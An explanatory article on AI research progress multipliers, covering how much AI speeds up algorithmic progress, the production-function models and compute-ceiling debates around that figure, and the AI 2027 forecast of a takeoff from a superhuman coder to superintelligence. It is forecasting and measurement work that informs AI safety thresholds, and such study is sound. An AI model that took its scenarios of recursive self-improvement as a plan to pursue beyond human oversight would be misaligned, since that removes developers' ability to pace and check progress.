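# AI research progress multipliers as a measure of AI takeoff

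## What a research progress multiplier is

A research progress multiplier is the rate at which AI research advances with help from AI, divided by the rate at which the same organization would advance without that help. A multiplier of 1 means AI adds nothing, and a multiplier of 2 means one year of work produces the progress that would otherwise have taken two. Forecasters use the figure to estimate how quickly AI could come to improve itself, and some AI companies watch related figures for signs that they need stronger safeguards.

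Interest in the multiplier comes from a feedback loop in which AI does part of the work of building its successor, so a better system may bring the next one sooner. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* sketches how early systems might speed up research a little, intermediate systems somewhat more, and later systems many times over by doing most of the research themselves. "Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about whether it will last months or decades, and how much AI already speeds up its own development is directly relevant to that question.

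Developers can make AI systems more capable by using more computing power ("compute") to train and run them, or by finding better methods and data, which get more capability out of the same compute. The second route is called algorithmic progress, or often "software progress". As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, researchers usually measure it by how much less compute a developer now needs to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that the compute needed falls about sixfold each year.

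Estimates differ on what share of AI progress comes from algorithms. AI 2027, a scenario that five forecasters and writers published in April 2025, put the share at about half. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed in *My picture of the present in AI* that it was probably the majority, perhaps around 60% or 80%. The share matters because the multiplier covers only algorithmic progress.

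### The thought experiment

Two of the scenario's authors, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, gave the fullest definition. Picture the leading AI company in two versions. In one, the staff use AI to speed up algorithmic progress however they like. In the other they may not. Neither version may do much scaling up of compute. Let the first version work for one week, then count the weeks the second version needs to make the same algorithmic progress. That count is the multiplier. If the company without AI needs five weeks, the multiplier is 5:

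multiplier = (algorithmic progress per week with AI) ÷ (algorithmic progress per week without AI)

Without the limit on compute, buying more chips would make a company's AI look as if it had become a better researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that the limit might still let the largest training run grow by 1% in total, so that researchers can try out new methods.

This experiment measures calendar time, including the days when researchers wait for a test run to finish. A company whose AI writes code a hundred times faster than people do can therefore have a small multiplier, if writing code wasn't what limited its research progress.

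### Dating a takeoff

Some authors say takeoff has begun, or has become dangerous, once AI speeds things up by some round number, but they apply these thresholds to different things. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt applies them to labor. A "3x AI" is as useful to a company as having its employees run three times faster, and a "10x AI" ten times faster. Greenblatt roughly estimates that a 3x AI speeds up overall AI progress by only about 1.6 times, and a 10x AI by about 3.2 times. The AI company Anthropic applies its twofold threshold to overall progress, so a 3x AI might well fall short of it.

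A threefold threshold also appears in a pilot survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey asked whether "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines larger training runs and better algorithms, so a model with twice the compute and algorithms that need half as much counts as a fourfold gain. Eight AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20%, and ten generalists with strong forecasting records gave 8%. The question concerns the observed pace of growth, whatever its cause, so a surge in spending on chips could in principle meet the condition with the multiplier still at 1.

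The alternative is to define takeoff as the time between two milestones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* uses human-level AI and superintelligence. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, chose an earlier start, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020), and set the end at 100%. The median takeoff in his simulations took about three years. He conceded that the 20% starting point was fairly arbitrary. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast from Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, measures takeoff from the full automation of coding to superintelligence.

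In this approach, the multiplier sets the length of the interval between milestones. Suppose people alone would need six years to get from one milestone to the next, and the multiplier rises at a steady percentage rate from 3 to 10 during the interval. Its average is (10 − 3) ÷ ln(10/3), or about 5.8, so the interval lasts about one year. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation works this way but treats the number of human years as uncertain. One could also measure the time the multiplier takes to rise from 3 to 10, without using capability milestones. This would avoid arguments about what counts as superintelligence, but the result would depend entirely on measuring the multiplier well.

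### Six quantities that go by "speedup"

Published figures for "speedup", "uplift" and "productivity" often measure different things. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from its Mythos model without making clear what the figure measured. Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published afterward by Redwood Research, distinguishes four of these measures. The research progress multiplier and the speedup of AI progress as a whole are two more, which makes at least six.

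A hypothetical lab has 400 technical staff who used to spend half their time writing code. AI now cuts a five-hour coding task to one hour and writes 90% of the lines. It doesn't help with the other half of their work, such as choosing experiments and arguing about what the results mean.

| Quantity | What it measures | The invented lab |
|---|---|---|
| Task speedup | How much less time one coding task takes with AI | 5x |
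| Share of work done by AI | Lines of code that AI writes, out of all lines | 90% |
| Serial labor speedup | How many times faster all staff would have to work, without AI, to achieve as much | 2x |
| Parallel labor gain | How many times larger the staff would have to be, without AI, to achieve as much | 3x |
| Research progress multiplier | Algorithmic progress with AI, relative to progress without it | 1.5x |
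| Overall progress speedup | The same ratio for all AI progress, including larger training runs | 1.3x |

All of these can be true of the same lab on the same day. The figure drops from 5 to 2 because AI doesn't speed up half of the job. The parallel figure is higher than the serial one because adding people helps less than speeding everyone up. Eight hundred new colleagues have to coordinate, and some steps can't start until others finish, so matching a doubling of everyone's pace takes more than twice the staff.

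The multiplier is lower again because ideas need testing. Researchers who work twice as fast want to run more experiments, but the lab's experiment compute (the computing power it sets aside for testing ideas) has not grown. A multiplier of 1.5 is plausible, though other assumptions would change it. If two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms, as Greenblatt guesses, and larger training runs supply the rest at their old pace, the overall speedup is 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 1, or about 1.3.

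The 90% figure doesn't convert into any of the others. People who now write a tenth of the code aren't necessarily ten times as productive. Greenblatt warns that AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than a tenfold serial speedup, partly because people spend time learning enough to instruct the AI.

Real estimates also vary with the kind of speedup being measured. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt put the serial speedup of engineering at 1.6 and the speedup of overall AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2, and either number could appear in a headline.

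### The lab without AI is imaginary

No leading AI company works without AI any more, so the bottom half of the ratio describes a company that does not exist. What people can observe, at least from inside, is the visible pace of progress:

visible pace = multiplier × pace that people alone would have managed

If the visible pace of research progress doubles, the multiplier may have doubled, or people may have found a good method that they would have found without AI.

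A dispute in November 2026 was about whether AI had caused a speedup at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubted that AI assistance was the reason. The argument uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for each model that Epoch AI derives statistically from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that frontier progress on the index nearly doubled in pace from April 2024, around the time that developers began training "reasoning" models to work through problems at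 length before answering. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI accounted for that speedup, and Anthropic's own trend steepened only in late 2025, by about the same factor. If coding agents had added a second speedup, the frontier should now be moving at four times its original pace, but it isn't. Each lab sped up only once, and Anthropic may simply have gotten its gains from reasoning training later.

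This shows why a doubling on a chart is weak evidence for a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's multiplier isn't necessarily close to 1, since AI help and late reasoning gains could both have contributed, and the index can't separate them.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and argues that the evidence has to come from inside companies. That evidence is also indirect. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track several indicators, including how researchers spend their time, the number of researchers and how much research spending goes to capital, because no single indicator reflects automation or its effects closely enough.

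Another response is to reason about the missing company by analogy. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, AI Futures Project compares an ordinary AI company with an imaginary SlowCorp, which has a fifth as many staff, less skilled, with a fiftieth of the working time. It guesses that the ordinary company would match SlowCorp's weekly progress in a tenth of a week or less. It then imagines a step of similar size upward, to an automated company with fifty times the ordinary company's working time, fifty times its workforce and only world-class researchers. If the step up speeds progress about as much as the step down slows it, automation brings a large multiplier. A skeptic can doubt that the effects are so similar, because SlowCorp has more computers than its staff can use, whereas the automated company would have too few for its workforce.

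Estimates of the pace of research without AI also change after the fact. The AI Futures Project has lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when AI 2027 came out. Until 2026, its forecasting model also treated the current pace of progress as if it came from people alone. The group dropped this assumption, calling it "increasingly false", because it made full automation of coding look closer than it was.

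### Without which AI?

Authors also differ on which AI the comparison company can use. In Greenblatt's list, it has either no AI or only the AI of 2020. In his essay on capability levels, it has whatever was public in January 2023. Kokotajlo and Lifland let it use AI from 2024 or earlier. Suppose the tools of 2024 make a lab 1.2 times as fast as it would be with no AI, and today's tools make it 1.8 times as fast. The multiplier is then 1.8 relative to no AI and 1.5 relative to the AI of 2024. This difference is modest now and would matter little at a multiplier of 50, but most current estimates are low enough for it to matter.

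The multiplier also depends on how many researchers a company employs. If a company dismissed researchers whom AI had made redundant, the imaginary version of the company without AI would progress much more slowly, and the multiplier would rise sharply even though the AI had not changed. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore base the comparison on one fictional leading company, whose staff and compute grow on their historical trends. They call this the least bad solution they have found, though it means the multiplier no longer refers to the people a real company employs.

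Developers also use AI inside the training process, where existing models generate training data and grade the answers of new ones. A commenter on Greenblatt's capability essay pointed out that reasoning training might not work at all without this. If so, a company without AI would be severely hampered, and ordinary models would already count as enormous accelerators. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do or typically do, and admitted that this made the definition less precise. The commenter then raised the opposite worry, that an AI mediocre at typical staff work but superb at mass-producing training exercises could set off very fast progress while its multiplier stayed under 2. Kokotajlo and Lifland make a similar distinction. Their company without AI may use models in a "static role", as a source of data or as the subject of an experiment, but not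 to choose, design or run experiments. This distinction is workable, but it does not resolve the commenter's second worry.

Holding compute fixed also complicates the measurement, because many methods help much only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and a factor of 4 in a run a hundred thousand times larger. Some apparent algorithmic progress in the past would then have occurred only because training runs were growing, and a company with fixed compute would get less of it, with or without AI. Davidson thinks the effect is small if companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, as he guesses they do, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

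### Work that nobody would have done by hand

AI changes what people choose to do as well as how fast they do it. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours making four changes to a program. AI then halves the time each program change takes, and the engineer starts making eight a day. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, a speedup of 1.5. The value of the engineer's output rises by a factor somewhere between the two.

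The gap widens as AI gets better. If program changes become five times faster, METR calculates a speedup of 1.67 for the old work and 3 for the new, and a gain in value of 2.24 under one assumption about how documents and program changes combine. The invented lab has the same proportions, so its serial speedup of 2 is in range. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people take on only because AI has made it quick. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, gives examples from his own workplace in Kwa (2026), such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. That might have taken weeks by hand, so the time saved is huge, but nobody would have spent those weeks on it.

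A reader of Redwood Research's blog objected on these grounds that two items on Greenblatt's list, the speedup of current work and the share of work done by AI, are close to useless. In principle the objection doesn't apply to the multiplier, which compares progress and so excludes hours saved on things that didn't matter. In practice someone still has to judge what the new work was worth. METR's ordering also depends on people dividing their time sensibly and knowing how much AI helps with each task, and METR doubts that they always do.

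Very capable AI might make discoveries that people would never have reached, and the multiplier for those would be infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that they don't know how to handle this. They suggest reading a multiplier of a million as a loose average over fields where AI is a thousand times faster and fields where no comparison is possible.

### Diminishing returns

The multiplier measures speed relative to ordinary human research, so it can stay high even while progress slows, as tends to happen when the easy ideas run out. In an example from AI 2027, the cost of training a model as capable as GPT-4 halves every year with ordinary human research. If the multiplier then jumps to 100, the cost halves every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have reached hard limits after five to ten more years, the AI reaches the same limits after 18 to 37 days, and progress on that measure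 stops, though the multiplier could be 100 until then.

A milder version of the same effect can hide the early stages of a takeoff. Suppose people alone would need one year for the next halving of cost, two years for the second and four for the third. If the multiplier rises from 1 to 2 to 4 over those three halvings, each takes one year. Costs keep falling at the same rate as before, so an observer might conclude that AI is contributing nothing, even though progress would have slowed to a quarter of that rate without it.

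Kokotajlo and Lifland leave the rising difficulty of research out of the multiplier. They include it in their estimate of how long people alone would need to reach each milestone. Both versions of the company, with and without AI, therefore start from the same point, with the same easy ideas already used up. Takeoff accelerates if the multiplier grows faster than research gets harder. In the AI Futures Project's later model, the fastest takeoffs usually happen when AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

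## How faster work becomes faster progress

In the hypothetical lab, a fivefold speedup in coding shrank in stages to a 1.3-fold speedup in AI progress. The formulas for the loss at each stage are simple, and people mostly disagree about a few of the numbers that go into them.

### From coding to the whole job

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

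speedup of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose coding takes four hours of an eight-hour day and AI makes it eight times faster. The coding then takes half an hour and the other work still takes four hours, so the day's work takes four and a half hours. That is a speedup of 8 ÷ 4.5, or about 1.8. Even if AI did the coding instantly, the speedup would be only 2.

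The law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they tend to do more of whatever has become cheap. Economists allow for this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given combination of inputs yields. Kwa applies the most common one, the Cobb-Douglas function, to a researcher's day:

Y = C^β × O^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code the researcher writes, O is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that went to coding before AI. If β is one half and coding becomes eight times faster, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This is well above 1.8 because extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. For instance, a researcher might run a quick test instead of thinking for an hour about whether it was worth running.

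The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function makes the ease of replacement adjustable:

Y = [β × C^ρ + (1 − β) × O^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The new symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, and ρ is the same information in a form that suits the formula. Kwa's example of a low σ is left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without the other. Butter and margarine have a high σ. If researchers divide their time sensibly, the speedup of the whole job is [β × s^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)). For coding that takes half the time and becomes eight times faster, this gives:

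| σ | Speedup of the whole job | Share of time spent coding afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 26% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.8 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 89% |

The same coding tool can therefore make researchers 1.8 or 4.5 times as productive. A company could narrow this down by finding out how its staff now spend their days. If coding has become eight times faster and still fills half the day, σ is close to 1. (Kwa works from the volume of code that Anthropic's staff produce, which raises problems of its own.)

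### From labor to algorithms

Faster researchers still have to test their ideas on computers. The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the pace of algorithmic progress as:

pace = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the company's current algorithms, and φ captures whether improvements get easier or harder to find as A rises. K is experiment compute and L is labor. F combines K and L into a single amount of research effort, using either a CES function or its Cobb-Douglas special case, K^γ × L^(1−γ), where γ is the weight on compute. The exponent λ is 1 or less and accounts for the effort wasted when many people work in parallel. θ is a scaling constant.

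The research progress multiplier compares two versions of one company on the same day, so θ and A^φ cancel out. Experiment compute is also the same in both, so only the effect of the extra labor remains.

Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research turns this into a rule of thumb. If S is the serial labor speedup, research speeds up by about S^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45. The exponents add up to 1 because a company whose staff worked ten times faster, with ten times the compute, should make progress about ten times faster. At fixed compute the second term drops out:

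multiplier = S^0.55

A simple rule estimates the progress multiplier as S^0.55, where S is the serial labor speedup. A speedup of 4 gives a multiplier of about 2.15. To double algorithmic progress, S has to reach 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Greenblatt thinks the rule is reasonable for speedups below about 30 but might fail badly beyond that.

The last step brings in larger training runs, which Greenblatt assumes supply a third of AI progress and carry on at their old pace:

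overall progress speedup = 2/3 × S^0.55 + 1/3

At S = 4 this comes to about 1.75. Overall progress doubles when the multiplier is 2.5 (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2), which requires a serial labor speedup of about 5.3.

In Greenblatt's estimates for Anthropic, made soon after the Mythos system card of April 2026, the gain shrinks at each stage. He guessed that AI made research engineering 1.75 times faster and all technical work 1.55 times faster. His rule converts the second figure into a multiplier of about 1.27 and an overall speedup of about 1.18.

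### How much depends on the exponent

Greenblatt isn't sure of 0.55, and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. They give very different answers:

| Exponent on labor | Multiplier at S = 4 | Overall speedup at S = 4 | S that doubles algorithmic progress | S that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.64 | 2.09 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

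With an exponent of 0.7, a company whose staff work as if they were four times faster has already doubled its overall rate of progress. With an exponent of 0.3, the same company's progress is only about a third faster, and its staff would need to work as if they were 21 times faster to double it.

The share of progress that comes from algorithms also matters, though less. With Greenblatt's exponent, doubling overall progress takes a serial labor speedup of about 7.4 times if the share is one half, as AI 2027 assumed, and about 4.4 times if it is 80%. As Greenblatt understands it, the AI Futures Project's model requires about 8 times. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, describes algorithmic progress as having dominated recent gains in capability, which supports a high share.

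The table can also be used to infer the serial labor speedup from overall progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from METR's investigation that Anthropic has already crossed its twofold threshold for overall progress (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). If AI caused all of that doubling, Anthropic's serial labor speedup must be about 4 with the high exponent, 5 with the middle one and 21 with the low one. A speedup of 21 is hard to believe when some people still doubt that it has reached 2. If progress did double, then probably either the low exponent is wrong or something besides AI contributed to the doubling.

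Growth in compute raises research effort even with no help from AI. Kwa points out that compute triples each year, which with an exponent of 0.45 raises research effort by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If a company had eight times the compute in two years and a serial labor speedup of 3.5, its research effort would be about five times today's, but its multiplier would be only 2 because the multiplier excludes growth in compute.

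Greenblatt chose his exponents by judgment, while *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) derives them from company budgets. Companies presumably divide their research spending between compute and labor to get the most progress, and at that split each input's exponent equals its share of spending. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at 59% to 75%, with a central value of 67%, which leaves labor an exponent of about one third. With that exponent, doubling algorithmic progress would take an eightfold speedup in labor.

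The estimates of one third and 0.55 may be closer than they look, because they apply to different things. Spending more on salaries adds people, whereas Greenblatt's S makes the existing people faster, which helps more. In the invented lab, tripling the staff was as good as doubling everyone's pace. If so, an exponent of one third on the number of staff is equivalent to an exponent of 0.53 on their pace. The close match with 0.55 is a coincidence, since the lab's figures are made up.

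### Is there a ceiling?

The exponent describes what a little more labor does today. Whether a vast amount of labor would keep helping depends on σ, this time between labor and compute. Under Cobb-Douglas, progress can always go faster if labor keeps growing. If σ is below 1, fixed compute imposes a maximum speed, however many AI researchers a company runs and however clever they are. With labor and compute equally important at the start, the CES function gives these multipliers:

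| σ between labor and compute | S = 4 | S = 30 | S = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.0 | 5.5 | 32 | none |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a speedup of 4, the rows hardly differ, and uncertainty about the exponent would be much larger than the difference. At a speedup of 1,000, they range from 2 to 32. A ceiling could therefore determine how fast a takeoff goes, but companies can't learn much about it from measurements at today's speedups.

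It also bears on whether a "software intelligence explosion" is possible, in which AI improves AI software ever faster without any new hardware. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, this can happen only if φ is above 1. But if φ is above 1, human researchers alone could eventually produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### What AI researchers expected

One way to look for a ceiling is to ask people who run experiments. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, describes March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee at their company, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies the labor by 900. The company would get extra compute to run the copies,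 but compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate.

Forethought summarizes the researchers' answers as a 2- to 20-fold speedup in progress. The most cautious researcher expected three years of progress to take two years and 30 years of progress to take ten. The boldest expected 60 years of progress to take three. The researchers also disagreed about whether the speedup would last. One expected three years of progress to take about four months but ten years of progress to take three or four years, whereas two others expected larger speedups over longer periods.

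For comparison, Greenblatt's rule with S = 30, leaving out the benefit of having 30 copies, gives an overall speedup of about 4.7. The alternative exponents give 2.2 and 7.5. The interviews are compatible with all three estimates.

Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run, and one said that experiments were already queuing for compute. They disagreed about how much more a large number of careful AI researchers could learn from the same machines. Their estimates of the gain ranged from 5% to a factor of 5 for eliminating bugs, and from 5% to a factor of 10 for running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible. One researcher objected that some techniques work only in large models, so researchers who relied on small tests would wrongly reject them. Others pointed to work that needs little compute, such as fine-tuning models for special purposes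 and building better software around them.

Five people are a small sample, and Forethought found them through its own professional networks. Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. They were also guessing about a company unlike any they had worked in, and they made their guesses before AI agents were very useful for research.

### What company spending shows

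Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily substitute for researchers, the companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. The strength of that response gives the estimate of σ, because a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute should raise compute per employee by σ%.

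The first version of the estimate counts raw compute and gives σ = 2.58, which means that labor and compute replace each other easily and there is no ceiling on how much extra labor can speed up progress. The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive even as compute got cheaper. This version gives σ = −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

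The data are too weak to choose between these estimates. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the employee counts include sales and operations staff. The most serious problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no figures for experiment compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which probably explains much of its near-perfect statistical fit.

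The one-third figure is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The ratio of experiment compute to training compute would then be nine to one instead of one to three.

The first result is also less secure than 2.58 suggests. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, σ fell to 0.89. They call their checks qualitatively similar to the main results, but a σ below 1 implies a ceiling, though at 0.89 it would be very high. Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

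### Arguments about the ceiling

Without good data on AI research, skeptics of an intelligence explosion have used estimates from other industries. Epoch AI pointed to an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economic estimates imply ceilings of between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

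Forethought argues that these figures overstate how much compute limits progress. In studies of other industries, the ratio of labor to capital usually changes by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. These studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And factories take years to reorganize around plentiful labor, while fast-thinking AIs might reorganize in days. I find the point about extrapolation hard to answer, but it is a reason to doubt any confident figure, including a high one.

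Forethought's other main argument is that research needs experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment takes. A company whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A skeptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that more efficient algorithms don't increase their number. Forethought answers that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed over the past decade, even though the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute.

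Forethought also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because unlimited expert labor could design better experiments and stop bad ones early. This is a judgment about the question in dispute, and Forethought acknowledges that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, used history to make a stronger case against a low σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. Over 13 years, compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and labor by only three or four. The reader argued that if σ were low, one of the two should be nearly worthless by now, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, but neither has happened.

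Davidson, who wrote the essay, found this argument persuasive against a ceiling based on raw compute, but weaker against one based on the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed much less. On the second version, companies have to spend more and more on compute just to keep the number of experiments steady, as they have done.

The reader also made an argument similar to the SlowCorp one, in which slower and less able aliens work on OpenAI's computers. Davidson said this was probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, but not a decisive one, because a defender could insist that extra compute wouldn't help the aliens.

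Training compute may also be a bottleneck. Epoch AI describes experiments in which a modern Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in small training runs and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. Adding researchers without making training runs larger wouldn't reproduce that growth in savings. Josephson adds in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. Davidson expects this bottleneck to slow progress only slightly.

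The two sides' forecasts are closer than their arguments. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could deliver a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year. The Epoch AI article leans toward strong bottlenecks and gives about a 15% chance of a similar gain. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labor replaces human labor but leaves experiment compute to future research.

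### Evidence that would fix the exponents

Chan and colleagues propose compute's share of research and development spending as an indicator, and rate it highly feasible because companies already track the costs for budgets and taxes. By Ho and Whitfill's reasoning, that share would give the exponents directly. Cunningham and colleagues note that even if companies don't divide their money well, the share would still show what the companies believe the exponents to be. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute.

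Such figures would need to list compute for experiments separately from compute for running AI workers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what companies spend on AI workers for research, and the amount is changing quickly. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If that compute comes out of the budget for experiments, a formula that holds experiment compute fixed overstates the gain.

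Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Suppose a manager answers 1.3 times, 1.5 times and 1.95 times. The first two answers imply exponents of about 0.38 for labor and 0.58 for compute. The third, which tests for a bottleneck, equals 1.3 × 1.5, as Cobb-Douglas predicts. A higher answer would mean that each input multiplies progress by more when the other grows too. The answers would still be opinions, and they would concern the number of researchers rather than their speed.

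A randomized trial would be better. A company could give some teams more compute and others more labor, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to be expensive with human staff and suggest using AI workers instead, which would also let a company test much larger increases in labor and look for signs of a ceiling on the gains. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Testing this for the largest models requires a frontier-sized training run, which few organizations can afford.

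## The AI 2027 forecast and its successor model

Kokotajlo and Lifland had none of this evidence when they wrote the takeoff forecast for AI 2027, so they relied on small surveys and a lot of guesswork. Their forecast is still the most complete attempt to estimate the length of a takeoff from multipliers, and they published enough of their calculations for others to redo them.

They assumed that a company builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, then estimated how long it would take to reach superintelligence with no increase in training compute. (A companion forecast, the timelines model, estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive.) They placed two more milestones in between:

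| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% interval) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research, as well as the company's best coder | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of zero | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 |
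| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, beating the best human by twice as much as the best beats the company's median | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, by a similar margin over the best professionals | 2,000 | none | April 2028 |

For the coder and both kinds of researcher, the company must also be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 AI agents for every human researcher, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times faster than a top human would.

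The human-only times assume fixed hardware and no help from the new AI. The 4-year estimate combines several guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher. If it weren't, it might need only new training exercises (about 2 years), or it might need exercises that take much more compute (about 5 years) or a scientific advance (also about 5 years). They expected this to take years rather than decades because researchers had overcome many similar barriers in the previous decade.

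Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the 19 years with a formula for diminishing returns. They assumed that by the time AI matches the company's median researcher, people have put in the equivalent of 10 years of research at the 2025 pace. Another 5 years produce the superhuman AI researcher, raising the total by half, to 15. The gap to the superintelligent AI researcher is twice as large by definition, so the total has to grow by half two more times, to about 34, which takes 19 more years. If the 5 years had been 10, the formula would have given 60 years instead of 19. A similar calculation produced the 95-year estimate, whose upper bound of a million years they think is probably too high.

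### From human years to calendar time

If the multiplier stayed at 5, the company would get through 4 human-only years in 0.8 calendar years. But the AI improves along the way, so the simulation raises the multiplier gradually from 5 to 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland say only that they interpolate "exponentially". Their published results fit a rule in which the multiplier grows by the same percentage with each human-year of work completed:

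calendar time = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) ÷ ln(m₂/m₁)

H is the human-only time, m₁ is the multiplier at the start and m₂ is the multiplier at the end. For the first step, the formula gives 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln 5, or about 0.4 years. The 15% chance of needing no time lowers the median human-only time to about 3.4 years and the calendar time to about 0.34 years. The published figure is 0.3 years, or roughly four months.

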